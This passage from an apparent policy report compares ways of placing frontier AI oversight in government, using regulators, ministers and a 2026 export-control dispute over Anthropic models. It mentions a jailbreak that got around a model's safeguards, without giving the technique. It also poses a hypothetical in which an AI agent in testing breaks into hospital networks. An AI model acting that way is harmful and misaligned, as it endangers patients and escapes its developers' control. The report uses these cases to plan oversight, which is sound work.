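The Trump administration considered a third model in July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal. The plan's supporters hoped to satisfy banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies annoyed by the sudden export controls on Anthropic. Both industries would have helped set the standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal that week, in which independent experts would review models and the industry would pay. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who rarely agree,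 praised his proposal.

Both plans borrowed from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires most firms that trade for the public to join it, and their fees fund it. FINRA drafts rules, which usually need the SEC's approval, inspects firms, and punishes those that break the rules. It can fine brokers or ban them from the business. Anyone it punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, so a private AI regulator might also be unable to shut out a developer on its own.

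A private regulator overseen by the SEC, like FINRA, could solve the pay problem, because federal salary limits would not apply to it. But this model suits brokers better than AI developers. FINRA can survive a dispute with any one of its more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI equivalent would depend on about five frontier developers, each of which might supply a fifth of its budget and much of its expertise. The SEC would have to catch any favouritism, and it has little experience of testing AI models. It also regulates companies mainly to protect investors, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders in July, though Anthropic listed its shares in November.

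When Claims Journal described the plan, the White House chief of staff was reviewing it and Trump had not seen it. The administration had not created the body by early December. Under the pledges that six companies made that month, the companies choose their own auditors. This arrangement uses industry money and private inspectors, as the FINRA model does, but has no regulator to approve the rules.

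### Delay, secrets and caution

Setting up a new agency can take years because it needs an act of Congress, confirmed leaders, staff and rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013.

The NRC avoided most of this delay because it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff. A law could likewise give an AI agency CAISI's staff, tests and agreements with companies on its first day. But CAISI is so small that the new agency would still have to do most of its hiring, and some CAISI staff might leave rather than move. A White House with hundreds of posts to fill may also neglect a very small agency, leaving its seats empty for years without intending to weaken it.

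Critics also worry that an agency outside the main departments would learn too little from the intelligence services. The NRC's example partly answers this concern, since it uses classified intelligence from other agencies to decide what kind of armed attack a nuclear plant must be able to resist. An AI agency could also borrow cleared staff from the NSA, much as OpenAI proposed for CAISI. But threats to nuclear plants change slowly, while AI testers might need to know within hours that foreign spies had stolen a model. A law would have to require the intelligence agencies to share such information, because a small new agency could not rely on them to share it voluntarily.

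ControlAI advises against placing the testers inside an intelligence agency because legal limits on how such agencies may handle information about Americans would complicate their dealings with American companies.

The objection that an independent agency would be too cautious is harder to answer. Officials may face a congressional inquiry for approving a dangerous product, but rarely for delaying a useful one. A separate safety agency also lacks the growth-minded managers who counter this caution in a department like Commerce.

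### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record

Critics of the NRC can point out that it had existed for 48 years before any reactor whose developer first applied to it, rather than to its predecessor, began operating. That reactor was Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which started up in 2023.

Most of that gap has other causes. After the mid-1970s, electricity demand grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled about a hundred reactors. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 then made nuclear power less popular and led to new safety requirements. When utilities became interested again, the NRC approved 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but utilities finished only two. Costs at Vogtle roughly doubled to more than $30 billion, mostly after the NRC had granted the licence, and the main contractor went bankrupt. The owners of two similar reactors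 in South Carolina gave up after spending about $9 billion. The commission's rules can add to building costs even after it grants a licence, but slow licensing did not stop these projects.

The evidence of excessive caution is stronger for new reactor designs. NuScale, a company developing small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for approval. The NRC's technical review took about three and a half years, and formal certification came more than two years later. Applicants also pay for staff time by the hour, so a slow review costs them more. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

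With existing plants, the commission has sometimes been too lenient. In 2001 its staff suspected that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracks in its reactor lid and considered ordering a shutdown by the end of the year, but they let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision to delay.

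One case cannot show how the commission usually behaves, but the combination would be bad for AI. A regulator could scrutinise an unfamiliar start-up for years while trusting the large developers whose staff it meets every week, which is close to what Stigler feared. A legal deadline for each review would help with the delays. To avoid relying on trust, the regulator would need inspectors who can test a model without depending on the developer's account.

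How much an agency would hold up the industry also depends on what it controls. A three-year review before release would be absurd for a product that is obsolete within a year. An agency that tested models within 30 days and could suspend them afterwards would have far less opportunity to cause delays, though it would sometimes act too late.

The NRC's experience in 2025, before the ruling in *Slaughter*, also showed how little formal independence can achieve against a determined president. In May Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its regulations and cut staff. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a reason, although the law still protected commissioners at the time. Another Democrat, Bradley Crowell, told senators in September that the administration could fire him any day for reasons he might never learn.

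By December 2025, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, about nine months ahead of schedule. The design may be safe, and a 2024 law had already encouraged faster work. But when commissioners know that refusing a licence could get them fired, outsiders can't easily tell whether a review was fast because it was efficient or because the agency was under pressure to approve. An AI agency in the same position would have trouble convincing foreign governments, or a sceptical public, that a model it had cleared was safe.

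### Arm's-length bodies in Britain

Britain has no constitutional rule like the one in *Slaughter*. Parliament can set up a regulator, give it powers that ministers do not share, and restrict the grounds for dismissing its leaders. These arm's-length bodies take several legal forms. Ofcom is a corporation with its own statute, the Competition and Markets Authority is a government department without a minister, and the Financial Conduct Authority is a company funded by the firms it regulates. Ministers usually appoint the chair and may publish broad priorities, but they cannot normally tell the regulator how to decide a case.

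Governments have reasons to give up direct control of a regulator. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, compared regulators in 17 countries and considered two of these reasons. Delegation can make a government's promises more believable, for example to an investor in a power station who may fear that a minister will force down prices before an election. It can also protect a policy from the next government. Both reasons could apply to AI. A developer might share its secrets more readily with a body that ministers cannot direct, and a government that cares about testing might want the testing to continue after it loses an election.

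A statute does not settle how independent a regulator will be in practice, and even the independence it grants on paper is hard to measure. In *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence*, a study of 175 regulators worldwide, Hanretty and Koop found that some common measures, including how a government appoints a regulator's executives, were unrelated to formal independence overall.

The CMA shows how large the gap between law and practice can be. Its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, resigned in January 2025, about halfway through a five-year term, after ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth made clear that they wanted someone else. Because he resigned, ministers did not have to prove that he had done anything wrong. They replaced him on an interim basis with Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business. The CMA had just gained new powers over the largest technology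 companies, and critics saw Gurr's appointment as a signal to go easy on them.

The CMA's later decisions do not clearly support this. In October 2025 it used the new powers to place Google and Apple under special supervision. Its staff and expert panels kept their legal authority, and replacing the chair did not give ministers control of individual cases. Still, the chairs of other regulators could see from Bokkerink's removal that they might be replaced too.

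Parliament could make such a departure harder to arrange. A chancellor who wants to appoint or dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, needs the consent of a committee of MPs. If UK AISI became a statutory body, its head could have the same protection, and a minister who wanted to replace the head would have to explain why to people outside the government. But the committee could not stop a minister from privately asking the head to resign, or the head from agreeing.

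## A minister whose brief crosses departments

The head of a regulator can tell MPs what a test found, but can't promise that the government will act on it. A minister can make that promise, and several governments have appointed a minister for AI.

There are four versions of the post, with very different powers. A cabinet minister who already runs a department can take on a coordinating duty. Hughes and Andrews of the Institute for Government give the example of Nicky Morgan, who was both education secretary and minister for women and equalities. Such a minister has a budget and staff but little time for the extra duty. A minister without a department has the time but must borrow the budget and staff. Two or more departments can share a junior minister, who works for more than one boss. Or a government can give the technology brief to a deputy prime minister, who outranks most of the colleagues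 whose help the job requires.

### One person to question

British MPs can question ministers in the Commons, send them written questions and call them before committees. Officials give evidence too, but they speak for their ministers and cannot change policy. If there is a single AI minister, an MP who wants to know what the government did about a dangerous model knows whom to ask.

Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed UK AISI. Two weeks later, the Commons science committee was writing to three secretaries of state to ask where the department's work had gone, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). In September, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wanted to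 know about AI regulation, he could write to one person, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan (2026) replied within a week and agreed to meet the committee in October, but on policy his letter promised little more than to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Supporters also argue that a politician can settle disputes that officials can't. Officials from two departments can only defend their own ministers' positions, while a minister can change position, offer a concession on something else or go to the prime minister. Nick Boles, who was skills minister in both the business and education departments from 2014 to 2016, came up with a levy on employers to pay for apprenticeships, as Prospect recounts. In the Institute for Government's *How to be an effective joint minister*, Boles explains that he could pursue the policy more effectively in the joint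 role because neither of his two bosses fully controlled apprenticeships.

The minister still needs to meet people who can commit their departments. Estelle Morris, a former education secretary, complained that other departments send only junior ministers and fairly junior officials to cabinet sub-committees (Owen 2023, *Cabinet sub-committees 'not effective', ex-education secretary claims*). Some participants at an Institute for Government roundtable thought that units spanning several departments had fewer turf wars without a single minister in charge, according to a write-up hosted by Oracle.

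### Shared ministers in Britain

Hughes and Andrews counted five joint ministers in Britain in 2010 and 16 by the middle of the decade. According to the Institute for Government's *Government ministers*, there were 11 in March 2026, among 122 people holding 149 ministerial posts.

Former ministers disagree about how well joint posts work. Jo Swinson thought that sharing ministers helped stop departments working in isolation. Mark Prisk, who worked alongside joint ministers at the business department, called the effect superficial because nobody was sure which department a shared minister belonged to. Damian Green, who handled policing and criminal justice for both the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, sometimes got contradictory advice from the two. One August, as duty minister, he had to write to himself to demand action from his other department. These politicians are judging their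 own jobs, so their accounts are better evidence of how the role can go wrong than of how often it does.

Ministers shared between departments seem to do best with one well-defined task. Richard Harrington worked across three departments on resettling Syrian refugees. The programme aimed to bring in 20,000 people by 2020 and reached that number in early 2021, long after he had left the role. Nadhim Zahawi, a minister in both the health and business departments, oversaw the delivery of Covid-19 vaccines from November 2020. When he left the post the following September, about four fifths of people over 16 had received two doses. But a separate taskforce had already bought the vaccines and the health service gave the injections, so Zahawi was coordinating organisations that had the money and staff.

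The minister for digital identity had a weaker position. He worked for two senior ministers while a colleague kept control of data policy, according to the official job description, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for Digital ID)*. Burnham scrapped the digital ID scheme in his first week.

A shared minister can also pull a small department toward the aims of a larger one. When the Foreign Office and Britain's overseas aid department began to share more ministers in 2019, Claire Godfrey of Bond, a network of charities, told Devex that in the worst case other departments' objectives could distort aid. By the following year the two departments shared all their junior ministers, and in September 2020 the Foreign Office absorbed the aid department, though the shared ministers didn't cause the merger. A safety institute that shares a minister with a business department could be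 pulled toward that department's aims in a similar way.

### How long ministers stay

The average British minister lasted 21 months between 1997 and 2015, according to the Institute for Government's *Short tenure of a junior minister makes preparation vital*. If ministers left at a steady rate, about a third would have lasted two years and fewer than a fifth would have lasted three. The institute's *Government reshuffles* recommended in 2020 that junior ministers stay for at least two years and secretaries of state for at least three.

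Baker and Nye found in *The IfG Ministers Database tells us a lot* that housing had 25 junior ministers between 1997 and 2024, or roughly one every 13 months. Secretaries of state have not stayed much longer. Those who started after the 2016 Brexit referendum averaged 15 months in post, according to an Institute for Government summary republished by Smart Thinking.

The AI brief has changed hands about as quickly. By the dates in *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Online Safety*, Viscount Camrose held it for 16 months and Feryal Clark for 14. Narayan took over in September 2025 and had served nearly 15 months by early December 2026, with a promotion on the way.

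Large technology laws take longer than that. The government published its plans for what became the Online Safety Act in April 2019, and the act passed in October 2023. Five secretaries of state and a temporary stand-in were in charge of it during that time. Officials kept the work going, but each new minister could reopen old decisions. Turnover also weakens accountability, because MPs may be questioning someone who was not in the job when the mistake happened.

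### What the AI ministers control

| Country | Minister | Budget and staff | Power over developers | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Kanishka Narayan, joint minister from July 2026 | Those of two departments, under more senior ministers | None specific to frontier AI | Growth and adoption, with more on safety from autumn 2026 |
| Canada | Evan Solomon, appointed May 2025 | Mostly those of the industry department | None specific to frontier AI | Adoption and domestic computing |
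| South Korea | Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister from October 2025 | His own ministry's | Investigations, orders and small fines | Industrial growth |
| United Arab Emirates | Omar Al Olama, appointed October 2017 | A small office | None specific to frontier AI | Adoption and the digital economy |

Narayan is the first British AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*), though he is not a full member. Attending matters less than it might seem. Baker and Nye argue that the growing number of extra attendees has stopped cabinet from working well as a decision-making body.

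His official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists 14 responsibilities. Nine are in the business department, including AI policy, semiconductors and special zones for data centres. The other five, including AI strategy, are in the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and now houses UK AISI. UK AISI is the only one of the 14 that is mainly about frontier risk.

The reporting lines are confusing. The Cabinet Office also contains a new AI Taskforce. According to the government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan leads the taskforce, which reports to him and to the head of the civil service. But its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, reports directly to Burnham, and the taskforce is based with another senior minister, Louise Haigh. If Vallance and Narayan disagreed, Vallance could take his case to the prime minister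 without going through Narayan.

The government reasons that technology underlies the whole economy and should not be a separate sector (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* (Dunlop) objects that the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments instead of the backing of one united department. A third department runs the government's digital service and its AI incubator. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) found it unclear how much of this work Narayan would oversee day to day.

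The post was mainly about growth at first. The taskforce's stated purpose was to improve public services and spread prosperity. On 1 October Narayan was still complaining of too much "doomerism" in Westminster, although he wanted a middle way between that and uncritical enthusiasm (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). Eleven days later, after public warnings from AI companies and their staff, he called public safety his "non-negotiable priority" and promised to legislate wherever necessary (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). In November he warned that a serious cyber breach was extremely likely and that public bodies and companies were not ready (Stan, *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*, 2026).

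One of his departments does contain UK AISI, which has more than a hundred technical specialists. But soon after the move, the institute lost its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. She stepped back from both jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair, and the government had not named a new adviser when it announced the change. A minister can only partly make up for the loss of a technical leader with direct access to the prime minister.

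In Canada, Solomon sits in cabinet but depends on the industry department for most of his staff. He is also responsible for a regional development agency in southern Ontario. He spent much of 2026 promoting AI. In July he gave an interview about why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt it (Nichols, 2026, *Q&A*), and on 25 November he was due to announce help for companies that build it (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026, *Government of Canada to make announcement on AI compute*). Between those dates he spoke more about AI's dangers. In September he said Canada was pressing for AI safety alongside its partners (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). He also called Canadians' safety the top priority (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*).

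A minister without legal powers can still embarrass a company. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. Solomon summoned the company's safety staff to Ottawa. They came, and OpenAI changed its rules on when to alert the police. The summons probably worked because the public was already angry. A summons over a disputed test result that few voters had heard of would create much less pressure.

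South Korea has given its AI minister the most power of the four. Bae, who previously ran LG's AI research lab, heads the ministry that enforces the country's AI law. As deputy prime minister, he can also call other ministers together to coordinate technology policy. But his ministry also funds Korean companies to build their own large models, and it promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines under the law.

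South Korea had tried this before. President Roh Moo-hyun made the science minister a deputy prime minister in 2004 and gave the ministry a role in allocating research budgets across the government. His successor, from the rival party, ended the arrangement in 2008, after less than four years, and merged the ministry with education.

In the United Arab Emirates, a long tenure wasn't enough either. Al Olama was still AI minister in 2025, eight years after his appointment, but he worked mainly on training officials and spreading the technology. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser, had far more influence over the country's advanced AI. He chaired G42, the country's leading AI company, and from 2024 also the council that directs AI policy and investment in Abu Dhabi. The argument about parliamentary questions hardly applies, because the country's national assembly is only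 advisory.

### Councils under the vice president

The United States comes closest to a cross-cutting minister when a vice president chairs a council of department heads. Trump instead chose the director of national intelligence to lead the 2026 task force and made the vice president an ordinary member. A vice president looks like a good chair because the president can't dismiss one and a vice president outranks every department head, though the history of vice presidents chairing the National Space Council is less encouraging.

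Congress provided for the council in a 1988 law, and George H. W. Bush set it up the next year under Vice President Dan Quayle. Bush wanted astronauts to return to the Moon and go on to Mars. NASA produced a plan that would have cost around $500 billion, and the council's staff thought the agency was ignoring cheaper options. The dispute contributed to the removal of NASA's head in 1992, but the council could not get Congress to fund most of the programme.

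In 1993 Bill Clinton left the National Space Council without staff or money and gave its work to White House science advisers. The law stayed in force, but the council did nothing for 24 years, while NASA kept working. Donald Trump revived the council by executive order in June 2017. It met eight times under Vice President Mike Pence and three times under his successor, Kamala Harris.

The revived council could give departments new jobs quickly. In 2018 it helped to produce a presidential directive that made Commerce, rather than the Pentagon, responsible for warning satellite operators about possible collisions. Commerce did not launch the first version of its service until September 2024, partly because Congress was slow to fund it. An AI council could probably transfer testing from one department to another as easily and then wait years for the money. Congress also has no regular way to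 question a vice president, so the American version lacks what may be the main advantage of the British one.

### When a minister helps a technical body

A technical body needs its own staff and access to models before a minister can do much for it. The minister can then turn its findings into decisions by pressing another department to act or by taking a bill through parliament. The minister needs the prime minister's support and some control over money to do this. Hughes and Andrews doubt that joint ministers are enough to coordinate departments, and recommend pairing them with shared goals, pooled budgets and joint teams.

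Keeping the promotion of AI companies out of the brief would also help, because a minister can face the same conflict as a department with two missions. A minister judged on investment has little reason to look for bad news outside a crisis. The drawback is that colleagues might find a minister with only a safety brief easy to ignore. In a crisis, they may be more persuaded by a warning from someone known to favour growth.

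Parliament could make the post more useful without new powers over companies. British governments normally respond to select committee reports within two months. Ministers could accept a similar duty to respond to serious findings from UK AISI, with a confidential version for MPs if publication would help attackers. If the minister changed, the successor would have to meet the same deadline.

The post is little more than a title if the minister cannot influence the technical body's budget or leadership, has no power over developers and must get two bosses' permission to act. It could even do harm, because the prime minister might refer every warning to the AI minister and assume that someone was dealing with it.

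## Dividing the work between several bodies

A government could divide oversight between several bodies. It could give each function to whichever body does it best, or give two bodies the same function on purpose, in case one of them gets it wrong.

### The case for overlap

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended deliberate duplication against administrative reformers who treated overlapping agencies as waste. He replied that engineers put backup parts in any machine that must not fail. If a car has two brake circuits that fail independently, each one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred.

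The same arithmetic applies to testing models. Suppose CAISI and the NSA each miss 30% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of flaws get past both (0.3 × 0.3). But testers read the same research and may copy each other's methods. If this causes both to miss the same 10% of flaws, and each still misses 30% overall, then each misses about 22% of the rest, and about 14% of all flaws get past both (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22²). The second tester still cuts the number of missed flaws by about half, but helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated, as in Landau's brakes example.

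A government has better reason to pay for two sets of tests than to give two bodies the power to stop a release, because a second veto raises the risk of stopping safe models. If each body wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, and either can stop a release alone, together they could stop nearly 10%.

The cheapest second tester for the United States is probably a foreign one. UK AISI already tests the same models as CAISI and, according to Transformer, has an agreement with it to share research and testing. UK AISI has found flaws that CAISI apparently did not, and American officials have no authority to stop its testing.

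Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor, applied the idea of redundancy to intelligence agencies in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006). The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks had recommended more central control, and in 2004 Congress created a director of national intelligence. O'Connell thought reformers were giving too little weight to the benefits of overlap. Two agencies that study the same threat may notice different things, and competition gives each a reason to do better. She also noted that rival agencies may hide information from each other, or do less because they expect someone else to do the work.

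A second opinion helps only if someone has to take it seriously. In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges. The Energy Department's specialists, who knew the most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for rockets, and the State Department's analysts agreed. The majority view prevailed, although the two departments were right about the tubes.

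### The case against it

Shared responsibility can leave gaps. In 2010, eggs from two Iowa companies gave more than 1,900 people salmonella. Agriculture Department staff grading eggs at one of the companies had seen dirty conditions there. But the Food and Drug Administration was responsible for egg safety on farms, and it had not inspected the farms before the outbreak. A similar gap could appear if an AI agent broke into a hospital, because CISA would know about the hospital's network while CAISI knew about the model.

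Dividing the work also means that companies have to answer to each body involved. In the ten weeks to the end of June 2026, Anthropic dealt with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, Commerce and several national security agencies, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A large developer can keep engineers in Washington for weeks, as Anthropic and OpenAI did that summer, but a start-up may have no engineers to spare.

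Disputes over jurisdiction can be worse, because they may exclude the people who know the most. In May the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Commerce officials objected that companies would cooperate less with intelligence agencies and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. The White House had CAISI delete its announcement of new testing agreements because it would conflict with a planned executive order. Gold reported that the White House also told CAISI to stay out of interagency meetings. A draft of the order would have given CAISI a formal mandate, but Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, and the version he signed on 2 June gave Commerce only a consulting role.

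### Tools for sharing a job

Law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that overlap between agencies is normal and that merging them is often the wrong solution. Congress divides powers for political reasons that are unlikely to disappear, and a merger can simply move the coordination problem inside a larger department. They recommend making agencies work together instead.

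The least restrictive option is a duty to consult. Congress could require an agency to ask another's opinion, or go further and make it respond publicly or get the other's agreement before acting. The AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security shutdown bill, uses a weak form of this duty. The homeland security secretary would give orders "in consultation with" the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The secretary could consult both and then ignore them. Requiring their agreement would prevent that, but it would also give two more people the power to delay a shutdown.

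Agencies can also sign agreements about who does what. These are quick to make and need no new law, but courts will rarely enforce them, and agencies can let them lapse when the people who signed them leave.

Joint rules last longer. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates cars' emissions, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates their fuel economy, issued coordinated standards so that carmakers could build one fleet to satisfy both. CAISI and CISA could similarly agree on one incident report, so that a developer would not have to describe the same attack twice. But joint rules are slow to write, and both agencies need the legal power to issue them, which neither CAISI nor CISA has over frontier developers in general.

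### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Washington tested shared oversight in June and July 2026, mostly without these tools. Officials had to make four main decisions.

| Decision | Date | Who made it | Legal basis | Part the testers played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Lutnick, at Trump's direction | Export controls | The NSA reportedly confirmed a flaw; CAISI's tests had little visible effect |
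| Restore them | 26 June to 1 July | Lutnick, after several agency heads approved | Withdrawal of the controls | CAISI and the NSA judged the fixes |
| Limit GPT-5.6 | By 25 June | Two White House offices asked; OpenAI agreed | None | Testing was still under way |
| Release GPT-5.6 widely | 7 to 9 July | OpenAI formally, with the administration's reported approval | None | CAISI tested the model |

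On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including one that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

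Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got around some of Fable's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They sent him to Bessent, the treasury secretary, and the two spoke that day.

On Friday, Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his letter followed just after 5 p.m. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline. When Amodei realised that the letter amounted to a shutdown, Lutnick told him this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

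The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes.

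It is also unclear whose technical judgement the order relied on. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings and acted after the agency concluded that users could remove the safeguards. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that issues export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation. When legislators asked whether his bureau had done it, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. Yet when Lutnick lifted the controls, he credited the bureau's evaluation in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

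One of Freeman and Rossi's tools, review by other departments, was available, but Commerce did not have to use it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. Lutnick had instead sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Kessler said such letters do not require those departments' approval. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that the public uses online.

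Testers had more influence over the decision to restore the models. Anthropic's talks with the government were stuck on 16 June. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

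Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, and each side had a reputation to defend. CAISI's unpublished results might settle the matter.

Anthropic also reported that eight other models, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, the NSA had confirmed that the safeguards could fail, but no one had shown that the failure gave attackers anything new. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, starting with how much they let a user do that existing tools don't. An agreed scale would have helped in June, although officials might reasonably want someone other than the developers to write it.

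OpenAI went through a similar process without any formal order. On 24 June, chief executive Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who wanted all the relevant parts of government to have tested and approved the model. By the next day, the cyber director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit the first release to government-approved partners, according to Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 26 June (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

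CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request, according to Claims Journal. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch, and the model was released to the public two days later. But a White House official insists in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted".

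That was legally correct, and OpenAI could have refused to wait. But it had just seen Commerce take a competitor's models off the market, and Kessler later told Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. One person quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". This may be worse for a company than a formal regime, because the company can't appeal a decision that nobody admits to making.

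### One emergency under each placement

In the following hypothetical, a hospital's security staff discover at midnight that an AI agent has broken into their network. The agent is running on an American developer's computers as part of an internal test, and it is attacking other organisations too. The hospital alerts the developer, which cooperates. The law lets someone in the government order a halt, and every body involved has staff on duty.

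All the timings in the table are assumptions, chosen to show where each arrangement might lose time. The hours in brackets are for each step alone.

| Placement | Who learns of it | Who verifies it | Who orders a halt | Total | Who can overrule the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central office | The office, from the developer's executives (2 hours) | Testers borrowed from a department (14) | A cabinet secretary, after the office presses for it (4) | 20 hours | The president, within an hour |
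| Unit in a line department | The unit, from the developer's safety staff (3) | The unit's own testers (8) | The department's head, after advice from lawyers and senior officials (12) | 23 hours | The department's head or the head of government, within 2 hours |
| Independent agency | The agency's duty desk, from a compulsory report (4) | The agency's own testers (8) | The agency's head or a commissioner on duty (4) | 16 hours | The full commission, if there is one, within a day |
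| Cross-cutting minister | The minister's office, from a technical body (5) | The technical body (8) | The minister who holds the legal power, possibly a colleague (12) | 25 hours | The prime minister, within 2 hours |

A court could also suspend the order in every case, perhaps within three days. An American president could dismiss the head of an independent agency at once, but would then need a replacement willing to reverse the order.

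The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. If the independent agency's whole commission had to meet before ordering a halt, and this took 28 hours instead of 4, the agency would be the slowest at 40 hours. If the central office had its own testers and they could verify the attack in 8 hours, it would be the fastest at 14 hours. The June order suggests that a total of about a day is realistic for a government that already has the power it needs. Anthropic shut down its models less than two days after Jassy's call to the White House and within five hours of Lutnick's letter.

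The time a developer takes to report matters much more than any of these differences. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 360 hours, over 14 times the slowest total in the table. A developer could legally wait that long while its agent kept breaking into hospitals. Requiring developers to report a continuing attack within an hour or two would save more time than moving the overseer to a better department.

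Export controls might not stop the model in this emergency. Lutnick's letter forced a shutdown because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, but a developer running an internal test could keep foreign employees away from the model and let American staff continue. Stopping the model might not end the attack, because the agent could have left software on the hospital's computers. CISA would need to help the victims while another body dealt with the developer.

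Arrangements that allow quick action can also yield quickly to pressure. If one presidential adviser can get a model stopped within hours, a chief executive who knows the president may get it restarted just as quickly. An independent agency's order would probably last longer, which is valuable if the order is right but harmful if it is wrong.

### Combined designs

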